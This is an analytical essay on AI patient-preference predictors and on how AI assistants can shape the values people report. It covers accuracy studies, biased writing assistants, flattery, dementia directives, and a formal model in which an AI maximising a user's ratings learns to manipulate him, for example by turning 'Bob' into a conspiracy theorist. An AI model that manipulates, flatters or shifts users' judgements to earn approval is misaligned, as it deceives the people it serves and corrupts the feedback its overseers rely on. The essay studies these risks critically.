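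Critics doubt that the personal material would influence the model enough. The bioethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn that even a fine-tuned model could fall back on views common in its original training data, and so attribute a popular opinion to a patient who held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can address by adjusting the training, and they want experiments to settle the question. They also suggest that a P4 should give its reasons so that people can check them. If it predicted that a patient named John would refuse life support, it might cite an email from 1990 in which he said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. His family could read the email and judge whether he meant it.

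That example also illustrates an objection from Marchegiani (2026), who argues that a P4 is unnecessary where the person left good evidence and unhelpful where they didn't. If John wrote that email, his family could find it with a search tool and wouldn't need a simulation of him. If he wrote nothing relevant, the simulation would have little evidence to use. The objection seems right about these extremes, but many patients probably fall between them, with dozens of remarks that bear only slightly on the question. A model might combine these remarks better than a tired relative could, but this hasn't been tested.

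Developers can also skip fine-tuning and tell a general model what the patient values. To test how far this changes the model's advice, Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models two patient cases and added a statement of what the patient wanted, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average the ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Making one model list the patient's values before it reasoned about the case did not increase the shift.

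Basu tested only two cases, and newer models may respond more strongly. He also asked for medical recommendations rather than predictions of what the patient would choose, and recommendations should depend partly on the clinical facts. Still, his results are a good reason not to treat a model's statement that it considered someone's values as evidence that those values affected its answer.

### Learning from dilemmas

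A third method relies less on old documents. The person works through a series of dilemmas while they still can, and the system uses their answers to predict what they would choose in new ones. The person helps build their own representative, as with Sim and colleagues' resuscitation proxy.

Dilemmas of this kind resemble a discrete-choice experiment, a standard research method in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several respects. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used this format to test GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each choice was between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. With five sample answers, its accuracy was 53%, barely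 better than guessing. With ten, it was 64%, and further examples added little.

However, the 50 patients were synthetic. The researchers had generated them from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes the earlier result of about 70% as coming from homogeneous preference data, and says it remains unclear whether language models can predict the choices of people who differ from one another. If the synthetic patients all wanted roughly the same things, GPT-4 could do well by predicting what a typical patient wants, but a surrogate is most useful for patients who aren't typical.

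*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from a team at the National University of Singapore, describes a "co-pilot" that also learns from scenarios. It tracks how the weight a person gives to longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others changes between situations, and it points out inconsistencies. The team reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This figure is hard to compare with the others because agreement could mean either that the system predicted choices people had already made or that people accepted its suggestions after seeing them. The default experiments showed how readily some people go along with an option that someone else has marked.

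### Should people state their preferences or show them?

Ruth mostly told her assistant what mattered to her. In the dilemma method, people instead make choices, and the software infers what they care about. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), using a series of gambles for real money with 267 American adults.

Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them, with their earlier choices still on screen. Ellis and Huang set up two AI agents per participant, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 choices and the other the written instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

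The agent given a participant's past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given written instructions. The difference is small but statistically significant, and two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people wrote them, since instructions written by an AI in the participants' position worked about as well as the choices.

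People who often violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, were harder to predict by either method, especially from what they wrote. For example, someone might choose a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but then choose a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30. The theory rules this out because both chances were cut to a quarter of what they were, so the relative odds are the same. Someone who chooses this way would have trouble writing down a rule that describes it, and may not know that they do it.

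Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When asked which agent should act for them, participants picked the more accurate one no more reliably than chance. So letting people decide how to convey their preferences to their representative wouldn't ensure that they chose the most accurate method.

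The design probably favoured learning from choices somewhat, because the agents were tested on further choices in the same format, some of them between the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students preferred one bet when they chose and another when they set prices, so an agent that learns from choices will naturally do well at predicting choices. In medicine, past choices rarely match the decision at hand so closely. Few patients have faced a dozen earlier decisions about ventilators, and what they have said may be the only evidence available.

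### What an accuracy score takes for granted

All these scores use the person's own answer as the correct one. When people form an answer on the spot, a match shows that the software predicted their answer to that question in that setting. With a different default on the form, some would have answered differently, and the same prediction would have counted as wrong.

The scores also assume that the answer holds still between the time the system learns it and the time of the test. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* draws on Auriemma's review of preference stability to put the share of patients who change their preferences unpredictably at about 30%. What this implies for a predictor depends on why they change. Suppose first that everyone has a fixed leaning, but gives the opposite answer with probability *e* each time someone asks. Two answers from the same person then agree with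 probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If 30% of answers differ between two interviews, this equals 0.7, and *e* is about 0.18. A predictor that knew everyone's leaning perfectly would match about 82% of their answers, and the remaining mismatches would be the patients' own slips. If the differences instead reflect real changes of mind, a predictor that had perfectly learned the old answers would match only 70% of the new ones, and it would be wrong about what the patients who changed their minds now want.

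So a score of 70% could be close to the best possible or well short of it. Researchers can check by comparing the software's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Earp and colleagues cite a model built from interviews that was about 85% accurate, and they compare this with people's own reliability after two weeks. Many tests avoid the problem by leaving people no time to change. Ellis and Huang's participants finished everything in 27 minutes on average, whereas a patient's emails may be ten years old when her doctors need an answer.

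An accuracy score also gives every mistake the same weight. In the Swiss survey, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. Software that answered "forgo" for everyone would be 92.2% accurate on that question, better than any system described here, but it would be wrong about everyone who wanted to be kept alive. Letting someone die who wanted treatment is usually a worse and less reversible mistake than treating someone for a few days who didn't. To judge a predictor, doctors would need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake and for which patients.

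### From hypothetical questions to hospitals

Doing well on all these counts would show only that a predictor can predict answers to hypothetical questions. A healthy person filling in a survey isn't in pain or short of breath, has no frightened family in the room, and can stop whenever they like. Critics of the P4 point out that patients are often poor at predicting what they will want. This Week Health's *Physicians Debate Use of Digital "Clones" to Assist With Medical Decisions* (2025) summarises the views of Emily Moin, a physician who cautions against relying too heavily on AI surrogates because they may misrepresent what patients value.

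The same doubt applies to the figures for relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that 68% is too high, because real surrogates have to absorb complicated medical facts while exhausted and grieving. Software doesn't get tired or grieve, so its advantage might be larger at the bedside than in a survey. But nobody knows whether patients would give the same answers at the bedside. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, by predicting their answers from earlier data and comparing the predictions with what they say shortly before losing it. That test would be much closer to the real decision, though it still couldn't include patients who are already unconscious.

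*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that 18 years after the original proposal, no clinic had adopted a preference predictor of any kind. In October 2025, Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reported that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who works with trauma staff at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, was taking the first steps towards a pilot. The Singapore team is extending its prototype as a proof of concept, partly to help older people who have no family to speak for them.

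How accurate a system must be before a hospital uses it depends on what it would replace. Earp and colleagues first argued that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than human surrogates. Critics replied that this standard leaves out the cost of building the system, securing the data and training staff. For a patient with no relatives or friends, a prediction as good as an average surrogate's could be a clear improvement, since the alternative is no personal information. S has a husband and parents who disagree, so a system used for S would need to be more accurate. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a system used to question surrogates or settle disputes between them should demonstrably outperform them. No one has yet shown that a system does so in a real hospital.

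## How much does an AI shape the values it reports?

In most accuracy tests, the person answers without seeing the software's prediction, so the test measures only how closely the prediction matches their answer. Someone who trains an AI surrogate by talking with it sees its answers, so the two may also agree because the person has adopted what the software suggested.

### Agreeing with a proxy after disagreeing with it

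The 86.7% agreement figure comes from a test of ACPAgent, the Singapore prototype that Sim and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a proxy in resuscitation decisions (ACP stands for advance care planning). Fifteen people aged 40 and over picked the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they chose whether they would want CPR before they saw ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons, and then said whether they agreed.

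Participants accepted the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases. But in 19 cases ACPAgent had contradicted the choice they had just made, and in 9 of those they said that its answer was what they would want. It therefore matched their own prior choices in only 56 cases:

$$\frac{56}{75} = 74.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{56 + 9}{75} = 86.7\%$$

The 12 points between these figures come from people moving to the agent, or at least saying that they had.

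ACPAgent matched 56 of the 75 choices (74.7%), only three more than if it had given everyone the most popular answer to each scenario, though nobody could know those answers in advance. Its matching didn't improve with training either. It matched 12 of 15 choices in both the first round, when it had no earlier choices to draw on, and the last. But the scenarios differed, so harder ones later on might have hidden some learning. ACPAgent's mistakes also leaned towards treatment. In 13 of the 19, it recommended CPR to someone who had just refused it.

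Sim and colleagues take the nine reversals as a sign that influence ran in both directions, which may be right, but their design can't establish it. Suppose a man refuses CPR, and ACPAgent then recommends it because he said he wanted more time with his grandchildren. He might realise he had overlooked something he cares about and correct himself. He might instead have given in to a fluent argument, and would have given in just as easily to one for refusing. Or he might still want to refuse but not think it worth saying so with a researcher nearby. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to show some people the opposite recommendation, and later ask everyone to choose again without the agent. They had no comparison group, and they asked people on screen only whether they agreed, not what they would now choose. Some may have accepted the reasoning without changing their answer.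 One participant complained that his yes and his no both came with conditions.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on a much simpler task that included part of the missing comparison. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed, so second thoughts alone explain almost none of the changes. But people may reasonably think that software is better than they are at judging faces, and they seem to have less reason to think it is better at judging whether they want to be resuscitated.

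ACPAgent's prompts could also carry a misleading answer forward. After each round, the software passed GPT-4o the person's choice and whether they had agreed with the previous recommendation. In a worked example from Sim and colleagues, the model uses the participant's earlier agreement with the bot as evidence of consistency. If someone agreed out of politeness in one round, the model would treat that agreement as information about their values in the next.

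The same example describes the participant as valuing independence, although nothing they entered mentions it. They had listed time with loved ones, avoiding pain and not being a burden. The word probably came from the prompt template, which gives "preserving independence" as an example of a goal people might have. A real participant might well have accepted the description, since few people would deny that they value independence.

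### Helping to build one's own agent

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tested agents on new questions after users had finished refining the agents. He chose household energy, a subject on which most people have few settled views. Twelve people in the UK answered questionnaires about their values, personalities and homes, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description for an agent to follow. In an interview, participants corrected the description, answered some energy questions, and compared their answers with the agent's. When the answers differed widely, Fell used the participant's comments to revise the description, then tried the question again if there was time.

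In a follow-up survey, 10 of the 12 users strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The users also answered questions about new scenarios, which Fell gave separately to the agents. Some agents took the same side as their users throughout, while others hardly ever did. In only one case, one strongly supported what the other strongly opposed.

The agents also differed from the people in consistent ways. People sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but the agents always took a side, and they held strong positions more often than people did. When a question called for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered near the middle of the scale. People talked about particular things, such as a sick child who might get cold, while agents talked about principles such as choice and transparency. One proposal would have slowed electric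 car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

No participant could have noticed these patterns, because each saw only their own agent. One agent that wrongly supports slower charging looks like a small misreading of one person, but several that err in the same direction suggest a bias in the underlying model. The agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed with each other, which is where knowing the individual mattered least. ACPAgent only narrowly outperformed the most popular answers, which fits this pattern.

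Fell describes three routes by which a person and an agent can reach agreement:

- **The agent moves.** One participant opposed discounted energy tariffs for poorer households, and the agent kept supporting them until its description said so explicitly.
- **The person moves.** A man who opposed automatic control of his appliances read his agent's answer and realised that he really objected to control by a third party. He was happy to use smart controls himself.
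- **Both move.** The person accepts part of the agent's answer, while the agent takes in some of the person's corrections.

Agreement by any of these routes can be good or bad. The man with the appliances seems to have understood his own view better, since he drew a distinction he could easily have rejected. The agent that learned to oppose discounted tariffs generalized too far from one answer and opposed a similar proposal in the survey, where its user was neutral. Another participant liked cheaper electricity at certain hours because it might stop people watching television all day. The agent stressed how hard some households would find it to change their routines, and the participant said it had captured everything they would want. Fell suspects that people sometimes approve of an agent's answer because it makes them look more considerate.

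He calls the process behind the high ratings an "overtrust engine". Participants tested their agents on only a few questions, and after revisions, the last answers they saw were usually good. People also tend to believe that a general description fits them when they are told it was written for them, which is known as the Barnum effect. Seeing their own details go into the agent may have strengthened this effect. Participants may also have wanted the agent to work well because they had helped to make it. All of this could raise their trust in the agent without making it more accurate.

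Fell doesn't treat the survey as the truth about what participants wanted, because their own inconsistency could explain some mismatches. But random variation wouldn't make the agents more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the participants. With only 12 participants, the study can't show how common the problem is.

Longer conversations may not solve it. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month. A language model then filled in a standard values questionnaire for each of them, using only the chats. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet in a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers over the one based on the model's. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued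 tradition. A similar bias in Ruth's assistant would make its report about her less reliable, though self-direction is not quite what she means by independence.

### Training people to fit a model

Unlike Sim and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to change people's answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training AI systems. People compare pairs of options, and an algorithm infers the goals that would explain their preferences. The algorithm needs a model of how people get from goals to preferences. If the model is wrong, developers can improve it, or they can try to make people behave more as it predicts.

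The researchers used a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. In one version of the scoring, each move costs a point, each coin earns a point, and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose that path A spends three moves driving away from the goal and picks up two coins, while path B spends three moves driving straight towards it and picks up none. According to the "partial return" model, people compare the points scored along each path, here −1 for A and −3 for B. The probability that someone prefers A is then

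$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

where *R* is the score for a path. According to the "regret" model, people compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Path A falls four points short, because its two coins don't make up for six wasted moves, and path B falls short by nothing. The probability of preferring A is then only about 2%.

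Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one model or the other in three ways. They displayed the relevant numbers beside each path, taught people to calculate them, or changed only the question. In the third, a control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Displaying the numbers and teaching people to calculate them both had clear effects, whichever model the researchers were aiming for. The effect of teaching carried over to a different game for partial return but not for regret. Changing the question had a smaller effect. With nine people in each group, it was statistically significant only for the wording about immediate outcomes. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to move people towards a third model moved them significantly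 towards regret instead. So someone who rewords a question can influence the answers without knowing in which direction.

The researchers argue that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing their goals. This is plausible because they had taught everyone the scoring rules beforehand. They could also use those rules to check whether answers that fitted a model better helped the algorithm learn the right goals, and usually they did. But when people learned to follow the partial return model, their answers fitted it much better and the algorithm learned worse goals from them, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the model. So influencing people can help a system learn what they want, but a closer fit between their answers and a model doesn't guarantee that it has. Nobody can run the same check on Ruth, because there are no scoring rules to compare her answers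 with.

### Changing opinions on public issues

Other researchers have tested whether AI changes what people think as well as how they answer. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue, and the writers' own opinions moved towards that side. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that most participants didn't notice the bias. The team planned to study how long the effect lasted.

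*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments by some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of it. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, puts the shift in attitudes at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of its range. Attitudes shifted even among the 30% or so of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

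The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks in advance and used other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while those of a control group did not. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards changed the shift.

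Warnings did help in an experiment with a chatbot that argued openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds while remaining truthful. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The results may differ because people who know they are in an argument can use a warning to resist, while people writing an essay think they are expressing their own views. The warnings also differed, since this one appealed to party loyalty.

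An AI can affect people's attitudes even when they don't write or argue with it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those who saw none, and the effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page.

These experiments show that influence is possible, but not how much of it an ordinary assistant has. In the writing studies, the researchers gave their assistants a side to favour, and nobody gave Ruth's assistant one. However, Fell's agents suggest that a model can lean one way without such instructions. The experiments also measured opinions on particular issues, which can change while the values behind them stay the same.

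### Questions, words, reasons and flattery

An assistant can influence what people say they value in at least four ways. Each leaves different evidence and would need a different remedy, but most of the studies above mix several of them.

An assistant affects which concerns a person thinks through by **selecting questions**. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models this for software that helps people choose products. In earlier models, users began with a preference about every feature that might matter, so the software should simply ask as many questions as possible. If users instead form preferences during the conversation, what the software asks and shows them helps determine which features they form preferences about. Suppose Ruth's assistant asked every week how she was coping at home, but never what she would put up with to see a grandchild grow up. She could answer every question sincerely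 and end up with a detailed view about independence and only a vague one about living longer. ACPAgent's designers gave everyone the same scenarios, so their study can't show what effect different questions would have had.

**Supplying words** can help people who struggle to express themselves. One of Sim's participants said that she didn't know how to speak for herself, but that the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". She may have been right, but people tend to recognize themselves even in descriptions that fit almost anyone (the Barnum effect), so their recognition is weak evidence, especially for a word as widely appealing as "independence". Researchers could test whether an agent's description fits a particular person by mixing it with descriptions the agent wrote for other people and asking the person to find their own.

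The assistant's words can also mislead readers without changing the writer's mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI help changes readers' impressions of a writer and their views. If the assistant turned Ruth's hesitant remarks into a polished statement, her doctors might think she was more certain than she was.

**Supplying reasons** is harder to detect, because the person can assess each reason and still get a one-sided set. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. An assistant could offer Ruth five sound reasons to refuse a ventilator and none to accept one, and she might agree with all five without feeling pushed. Williams-Ceci's experiment helps to separate the effect of reasons from that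 of writing with the assistant, because one group read the arguments as a list. But it doesn't establish why writing adds to the effect. People may infer what they believe from what they have just written, or they may find the assistant's arguments easier to recall.

**Flattery** may turn a person's tentative remark into a firm opinion, even if the assistant only approves of what the person has already said. One of Sim's participants criticised ACPAgent for being too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him. Fell's participants found that the descriptions of them tended to be complimentary, and some were torn between enjoying the compliments and correcting them. Agreement scores can't detect flattery, because an agent that always endorses the person's last answer will score perfectly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses a better method, which is to give people AI assistants with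 different personas and examine the effect on their opinions, their confidence in those opinions, and their view of the assistant. Confidence matters a great deal for a surrogate, because doctors should give more weight to a settled conviction than to a passing thought.

### Influence over years

Ruth talked with her assistant for two years, far longer than anyone in these studies. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects and don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repetition, so Jakesch's question from 2023 remains open for writing assistants. Yun's participants chatted for about a month, but the study examined how they saw the AI's account of their values, not whether the chats had changed those values.

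A simple model shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose that each weekly conversation moves someone's view by an amount *s*, always in the same direction, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. Over many weeks, the total shift approaches

$$\frac{s}{1-r}$$

If *s* is 0.1 points on a five-point scale and half of the shift survives each week (*r* = 0.5), the total levels off at 0.2 points, a negligible amount. If 95% survives, the total nearly reaches its limit of 2 points, half the length of the scale, within two years. A single-session experiment can estimate *s* but not *r*. Real influence would probably be less regular. People may start to resist, or have less room to move once they are mostly convinced, and events in their lives may matter more than any conversation.

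To measure long-term influence properly, researchers would need to record people's values before they start using an assistant, then randomly assign them to assistants that ask, phrase and argue in different ways. Other groups would talk regularly with a person, or with nobody. The comparison with a person matters because relatives and doctors also choose questions and offer reasons, and none of the experiments above compares their influence with an AI's. Someone unconnected with the assistant would interview everyone at intervals. The study would also need to include seriously ill people, whose views might be firmer than those of people writing essays about fracking, or easier to influence because they are frightened and tired.

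Even that study would give only averages for groups. The best evidence about Ruth herself is probably the record of her conversations. It might show who first mentioned independence, whether the assistant ever presented the case for more time, and how it responded when she hesitated. The record could not show what she decided when she wasn't talking to the assistant.

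## Which preferences count when they change?

Even with a complete record of Ruth's conversations, her doctors would have no rule for choosing between the view in her emails and the one she reached with the assistant. Medical ethicists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether to follow a dementia patient's earlier directive when doing so would end a life she now enjoys.

### Margo's directive

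As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, Bae (2018) imagines that she refused because a life with dementia would lack things she thought essential, such as self-awareness. Suppose Margo now catches pneumonia and antibiotics would probably cure it.

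Dworkin thought that her doctors should follow the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he had argued that we can consider a person with dementia as she is now or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage. These perspectives can give conflicting answers about her interests. Dworkin favours the whole-life perspective for two reasons.

Dworkin's first reason concerns Margo's welfare. People have an interest in pleasant experiences, but they also have what he calls critical interests, which concern what makes their life good as a whole, such as raising children well. Margo's directive expressed a critical interest, and he thinks she still has it even though she has forgotten it. Antibiotics would give her more pleasant days, but her life would then end in a way she had thought bad. His second reason concerns autonomy. He thinks we respect people's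 choices mainly so that they can shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority of her earlier decision.

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. One reason to agree is that Margo signed hers without knowing what dementia would be like for her. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and following the directive does little to serve the values behind it. But if she thought a life without self-awareness was not worth having, however pleasant, her present happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken. Doctors who have only the signed form can't tell which reason she had.

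In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska denies Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and she questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Both objections rest on the capacity to value things, which she argues people can keep after they lose the ability to survey their lives as a whole. Dworkin's argument therefore holds for Margo if she merely finds painting pleasant. But if she takes pride in her pictures and minds when one goes wrong, she still cares about something in the way his argument says she can't.

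A more radical reply is that autonomy gives us no reason to follow the directive. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires honouring only the desires we can attribute to her now. A patient under anaesthetic still has her desires in this sense, since she will wake up with them, but Margo has lost the one she wrote down. This view has a serious drawback, because many people write directives precisely to govern a time when they will no longer hold their present views.

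An AI surrogate would favor one side of this dispute even if nobody had chosen that side. If developers trained it on what Margo wrote before her illness, its answers would reflect her earlier values. Under Ahmad's "frozen self" objection, that would be an error, but Dworkin would consider it correct. Making the surrogate more accurate wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether it should represent Margo as she was or as she is now.

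### Choosing for changing selves

Dworkin assumes that there is a single person whose whole life we can consider. He discusses the objection that personal identity requires psychological continuity, so if dementia has cut every important link of memory and personality, the original person has ceased to exist and the patient is someone new. Margo's directive would then be an instruction to let somebody else die. Dworkin himself thinks identity survives dementia. The objection also has the strange consequence that the new person would not own Margo's house or be her daughter's mother.

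Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the psychological connections between earlier and later stages of a life come in degrees and matter more than identity. If so, Margo's earlier wishes might lose authority gradually as the connections weaken. Parfit also considered a man who, when young, most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Most desires apply only as long as we still have them. Someone who books a table for Friday because she wants Thai food doesn't want to eat it if she has gone off it by then. Margo's refusal resembles the young man's ambition, because she meant it to apply to a later self who might not share it. A surrogate who finds an old preference therefore has reason to ask whether the person meant it to hold even if she changed her mind.

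Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, and gives the values of each a weight in the decision. Suppose that the earlier Margo would rate another year with dementia at −10 and the present Margo would rate it at +4. If the earlier self has weight *w* and the present self has the rest, the year is worth

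$$-10w + 4(1-w) = 4 - 14w$$

which is positive only if *w* is below about 0.29. This makes compromise possible, which neither Dworkin nor his critics offer. But someone has to choose the weights, and the sum makes sense only if the two Margos' ratings are on the same scale.

### When the AI can change the judge

Margo's disease changed her, and her surrogate only has to decide how to respond. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a harder case, in which the AI that serves a person can also change how the person will judge its service. They start from a standard model of decision-making, in which an AI takes actions, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed "reward function" scores each step. Their version lets the scoring change too:

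$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of states that the person might be in as a judge. Each such state, θ, includes anything that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
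- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the rating that the person in state θ gives to that step.

Different versions of the person can now rate the same event differently. If one course of action is best by every version's ratings, there is no difficulty. Carroll and colleagues call any other situation normatively ambiguous, because the model doesn't determine what the AI should do.

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His ratings are as follows.

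| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob also rates what happens when he is the other version. Natural Bob, for example, doesn't want to see this material even if he comes to like it.

Suppose that developers train the AI to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings as they occur. The first conspiracy video costs 100, because natural Bob rates it, but influenced Bob rates every later one at +100. Over *H* steps, the AI collects

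$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

by influencing him throughout, compared with 10*H* for leaving him alone. After two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so influence doesn't pay. After three they are 100 and 30, and the gap grows from there. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and his ratings will suggest that it is serving him very well.

Limiting the AI to short-term planning would protect Bob, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait gets high ratings immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not. An AI can also influence people without planning to. Carroll and colleagues count as influence any change, including side effects, in how a person's judgement develops compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An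 assistant trained only to get approval for its next reply could still have changed Ruth's judgement a great deal over two years.

### Whose ratings should count?

A designer could use ratings other than the ones Bob gives as he goes along. The next table shows his example over three steps, starting from natural Bob.

| Ratings that count | Total if the AI influences Bob | Total if it does nothing | What the AI does |
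|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob's | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
| Bob's as they occur | 100 | 30 | Influences him |
| Final Bob's | 300 | 30 | Influences him |
| Every possible Bob's | −300 (natural), 300 (influenced) | 30 (natural), −300 (influenced) | Nothing |

Using **initial preferences** gives the right answer here, but only because of where Bob started. If the AI had met him as a conspiracy theorist, it would have worked to keep him one, pulling him back whenever he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt Parfit's example of a poet to show that serving someone's initial preferences can change the person. In their version, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into writing and keeps him there, although once he is writing, he rates it at −10 per step.

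The natural defence of counting **current preferences** is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Carroll and colleagues answer with a case in which both versions of someone want the AI to leave them alone. The original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. An AI that adds up ratings as they occur will still influence this person at every step but the last, because the influenced self rates both options higher. Over ten steps, this earns 185 points, compared with 50 for always leaving the person alone.

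The model doesn't specify how high or low Bob's ratings should go. A defender might say that the numbers in his case are wrong, and that natural Bob would rate becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 if he really dreaded it. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and natural Bob could lower his again.

**Final preferences** appeal to anyone who thinks people judge best in hindsight. They also give the AI the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count. In Bob's case, the AI has an incentive to influence him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to training chatbots with RLHF, where people judge a response only after reading it, when flattery may already have affected them.

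**Idealized preferences** are those a person would have under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This would rule out influenced Bob if his views depend on falsehoods. But nobody can put Bob in these conditions and ask him, so the AI has to guess what he would say. Someone also has to choose which conditions count as better. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people may or may not want full information, calm and time to reflect to govern their choices. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of their lives. If Ruth thought she understood her illness best on her worst nights, it would be a mistake to rely on what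 she would want when rested and detached.

**Every version's preferences** can count at once under a rule that Carroll and colleagues devised themselves. The AI may follow a policy π only if each possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

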